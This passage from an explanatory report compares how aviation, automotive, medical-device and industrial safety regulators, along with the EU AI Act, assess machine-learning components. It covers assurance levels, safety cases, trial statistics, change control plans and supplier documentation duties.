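| June and August 2025 | Daedalean aims for the end of 2025 |
| October 2025 | Certification by both authorities is still under way |
| Undated later report | Soudain expects a traffic detector to get approval, potentially, early in 2026 |
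| January 2026 | Destinus completes its purchase of Daedalean |
| September 2026 | EASA describes its AI work without naming an approved system |

The first date comes from *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), where "Level 1" means AI that assists a person and is unrelated to assurance levels A to E. The early-2026 forecast comes from a background note to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, which is weaker evidence than a statement from EASA. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois suggested that a runway-overrun warning system might be certified before the traffic detector.

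EASA does not appear to have approved the detector by early October 2026. Its September paper lists guidance, research and a proposed rule as recent work, but no approved product. AVweb covered the agency's AI conference the same week and mentioned no approval either. EASA could have issued a certificate without much publicity, but Gouverneur had said that a first certification would be "practically writing history", so the company would have had good reason to announce one.

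Technical difficulty is only one possible reason for the delay. Another is the takeover of Daedalean by Destinus, which makes military aircraft and missiles. According to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), Destinus's founder planned to use Daedalean's technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones while continuing the civil work. Neither Destinus nor EASA has publicly attributed the delay to the takeover.

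### Why EASA leaves out levels A and B

EASA will not yet accept level A or B items in a machine-learning constituent. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this is because aviation has little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted techniques for assuring it at those levels. EASA intends to reconsider as the techniques improve.

Testing alone cannot replace the missing techniques, because demonstrating the level B failure rate would take decades even with 100 test units. Traces and structural coverage supply the remaining evidence for conventional software, but not for a neural network. The evidence for networks is therefore weakest for the functions whose failure could do the most harm.

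The exclusion applies only to items inside the machine-learning constituent. EASA's Issue 02 guidance still covers systems whose failures range from minor to catastrophic, so a designer might hope to put a level C network inside a more critical system and let conventional parts contain its errors.

EASA also restricts that option. It does not allow a lower assurance level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system. The airport sign reader uses two level D networks in a level C system, so its designers would have to convince EASA that the architecture limits the effects of network failures, including those that both networks share.

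The FAA has no equivalent ban in the roadmap that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, but it plans to start with narrow uses such as level D advice. It also suggests testing in settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations, where a failure puts fewer people at risk.

### Cars: a safety case before sale and monitoring afterwards

Carmakers cannot avoid severe harm in the same way, because a self-driving car can kill someone from the first day. Automotive rules therefore combine a safety argument with evidence from the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the industry's existing safety standards to AI. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, connect them to data and tests, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and plan how to monitor the system in use. The document is voluntary and does not set a score that every network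 must reach.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the safety case in more detail. It lists hazards and questions, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor examines the result. The standard does not require a particular design or a fixed number of test miles.

Its method of monitoring is useful for opaque components because it can show that a safety claim is false without anyone knowing which weights caused the car's behaviour. Each safety performance indicator tests a claim in the safety case against what happens on the road. Suppose a developer claims that its cars brake hard without good reason at most once in 10,000 kilometres. If the fleet covers 10 million kilometres and records 1,400 such events, it has exceeded the limit of 1,000. The claim is false even if nobody has had an accident,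 and the developer has to correct the car or the argument.

But somebody has to think of the indicator. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may record no event, particularly if the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and allows approval of automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first covered speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour and later up to 130. The approval authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car on tracks and roads. The manufacturer supplies a formal description but can keep more detailed material on its own premises, open to inspection.

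Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked, and the car must stop itself if the driver does not respond. A recorder stores when the system was active and when it asked the driver to take over. The authority's decision rests on the whole car's behaviour and fallback. The public cannot see how much the authority learned about individual networks or their suppliers.

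UN negotiators have drafted broader rules for automated driving that would apply beyond motorways. One draft is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Both require an audited safety management system, a safety case, physical tests, and reports on performance in service. Regulation 157 is still in force in October 2026. Even if the broader approval rule was adopted in June 2026, as scheduled, it could not yet be in force, because a new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after adoption.

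### Medical devices: patient trials and planned updates

In medicine, a small failure rate can matter and still be large enough to measure. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a general practice should refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images first. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, based mainly on a study of 900 patients at 10 primary-care sites.

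Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software found 173 of them (87.4%) and missed 25. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. Missing one in eight would be an unacceptable error rate for an autopilot, but it can be tolerable for a screening test if many patients would otherwise not be examined. A trial of ordinary size can also measure an error rate this high, which reduces the need to explain the model's weights.

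Most AI devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. IDx-DR had no suitable predecessor and went through a separate procedure for new types of device, but later eye-screening products could claim equivalence to it. Equivalence concerns use and performance, so two equivalent devices can have completely different training data.

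Retraining would normally raise the question of whether the manufacturer needs a new clearance. Congress gave the FDA a way around this in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application and, if the FDA authorises it, can make the listed changes later without another submission. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

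| Part | Contents for an imaginary retina scanner |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model each year to work with two additional cameras |
| Modification protocol | Data to collect, training method, test patients, minimum accuracy, how to release or reject an update |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes might affect one another |

The plan treats retraining as a controlled procedure rather than an edit to a known part of the program. The new version must pass the agreed tests whether or not anyone can say which weights changed. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft company Joby Aviation told a panel that Evans reported on that aviation needs a similar way to update models safely without fully recertifying them.

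The tests have to be large enough to detect a decline in performance. With 198 diseased patients, a measured detection rate of 87.4% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 4,200 patients with the disease. A manufacturer that tests many retrained versions on the same patients and keeps the best can also pass by luck, so it needs fresh test data from time to time.

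Outsiders see much less of the evidence than the FDA does. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average summary disclosed 3.3 of these items. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its foreign partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

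A hospital with such a summary often cannot tell whether the training patients resembled its own. The FDA may have had this information in the confidential application, so the study measures public disclosure, not the quality of the review. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the agency a software bill of materials. The bill lists software libraries but need not describe the people whose scans trained the model.

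### Industrial machinery: sorting AI by the methods available

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, asks whether engineers have suitable methods for assuring a given kind of AI. It defines three classes:

| Class | Can engineers apply existing safety standards? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | They develop and review the AI by the usual methods |
| II | Not completely, but they can identify other methods that establish the necessary properties | They add those methods, with tests or safeguards to compensate for the gaps |
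| III | No, and they cannot identify a sufficient set of other methods | They have little basis for relying on the AI for safety |

The class depends on the state of knowledge as well as the model. A small network with a few numerical inputs is easier to justify than one that recognises people in a crowded workshop, because engineers can write properties for the small network and prove them. A new method could move an unchanged technology from class III to class II.

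The report also classifies AI by its use. A network that stops a robot when a person comes near performs a safety function. A network that only plans the robot's movements does not, if a conventional light curtain stops the machine. It can still affect safety indirectly, since a bad planner may send the arm towards people more often, and the light curtain then has to stop it more often. The report is least strict when designers isolate the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function.

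TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to have met. ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. Until there is an agreed specification, an assessor can use the three classes to identify a problem but has to work out with the manufacturer what evidence is enough.

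### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these records. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if, among other cases, it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under listed EU laws. According to Mondaq, draft guidelines from the European Commission give "safety component" its own meaning under the Act, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a narrower definition in the law for its product.

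Suppose the maker of the retina scanner adapts ConvNeXt-Base, as the runway supplier did:

| Provision | General duty | For the retina scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | Identify the pre-trained model and how the maker changed it; describe the data's origin, selection and labelling; include signed and dated test reports |
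| Article 12 | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life | Keep enough information to investigate risks and monitor performance |
| Article 25 | Agree in writing what information, access and help suppliers will provide | Obtain this from the labelling contractor and the sellers of data or components |

Annex IV also calls for a description of the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its parameters, but not for a link between each requirement and particular weights. It is strongest on provenance, including the use of other companies' models, which public model pages often omit.

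Article 25 has a gap at the same point in the supply chain, because its duty to make a written agreement does not cover companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. ConvNeXt-Base is an image classifier with a permissive licence, so Meta would probably have no duty to make an agreement with the scanner's maker. The maker must still describe the pre-trained model in its own file, though the person who could answer the assessor's questions may have no duty to do so. Even suppliers covered by the duty can protect their trade secrets.

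A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as certain AI in hiring or critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by the listed EU laws has until 2 August 2028.

The amendment may also narrow the duties. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) allows limits on particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives the same or better protection. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the articles that can be limited include 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duties on documentation, logs and supplier cooperation. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts, so the scanner's maker could have only a year before the deadline to find out which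 records each law requires.

For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, including Articles 11 and 12. EASA's rulemaking task description, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, therefore aims to meet those requirements and then apply them to the aviation fields named in Article 108. NPA 2025-07 is the task's first proposal.

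The supplier duty in Article 25 is in the next section of the Act, so Article 108 does not extend it to aviation. The maker of the runway camera would have to rely on contracts, or on any requirements EASA sets, to get records from its suppliers. EASA wants to trace each model back to its raw data, so it has a reason to ask for these records, but a rule addressed to the applicant cannot oblige an unrelated publisher to provide them. The August 2028 date also does not directly set the camera's deadline, which depends on the aviation rules.

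### Do regulators ask too little, or too much?

The best evidence for critics who think regulators accept too little insight comes from medicine. The public summaries are thin, and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices. Sixty devices accounted for all of these recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

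This is a good reason to demand clinical tests before sale. It is a weaker reason to demand explanations of the model, since a recall can result from an ordinary software fault, and a heatmap would not have replaced the missing trial. There is a stronger reason to demand more information about data, because it lets a hospital or an assessor judge whether a trial applies to the patients or conditions at hand.

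The opposite complaint is that authorities demand so much of new systems that people keep using something worse. Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel reported by Evans that technology could outpace regulation and that developers might never get the chance to prove the technology's safety benefits. He wants authorities to accept more evidence from simulation, a change that would benefit his company.

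Road data strengthen this argument. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. If that result holds elsewhere, a rule that kept such cars off the road until someone could explain their networks would lead to more deaths.

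Waymo made the comparison itself, and its cars operate in selected cities with extensive monitoring. The comparison is also weak evidence about deaths alone, because by the 3/p rule, 56.7 million miles without a death could rule out only a rate above about 5.3 per 100 million miles, roughly four times the US average. Waymo could collect the evidence because US federal law does not require approval of a car's design before it goes on the road. Its record is therefore an example of what a strict rule might have delayed, rather than of a regulator refusing a safer system.

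Aviation has no comparable record for Daedalean's detector. Even an imperfect detector would help a pilot who misses a glider, provided that false alarms do not distract the pilot and the display does not encourage less looking outside. Measuring the benefit would require comparing pilots with and without the system, including how often each group fails to see another aircraft.
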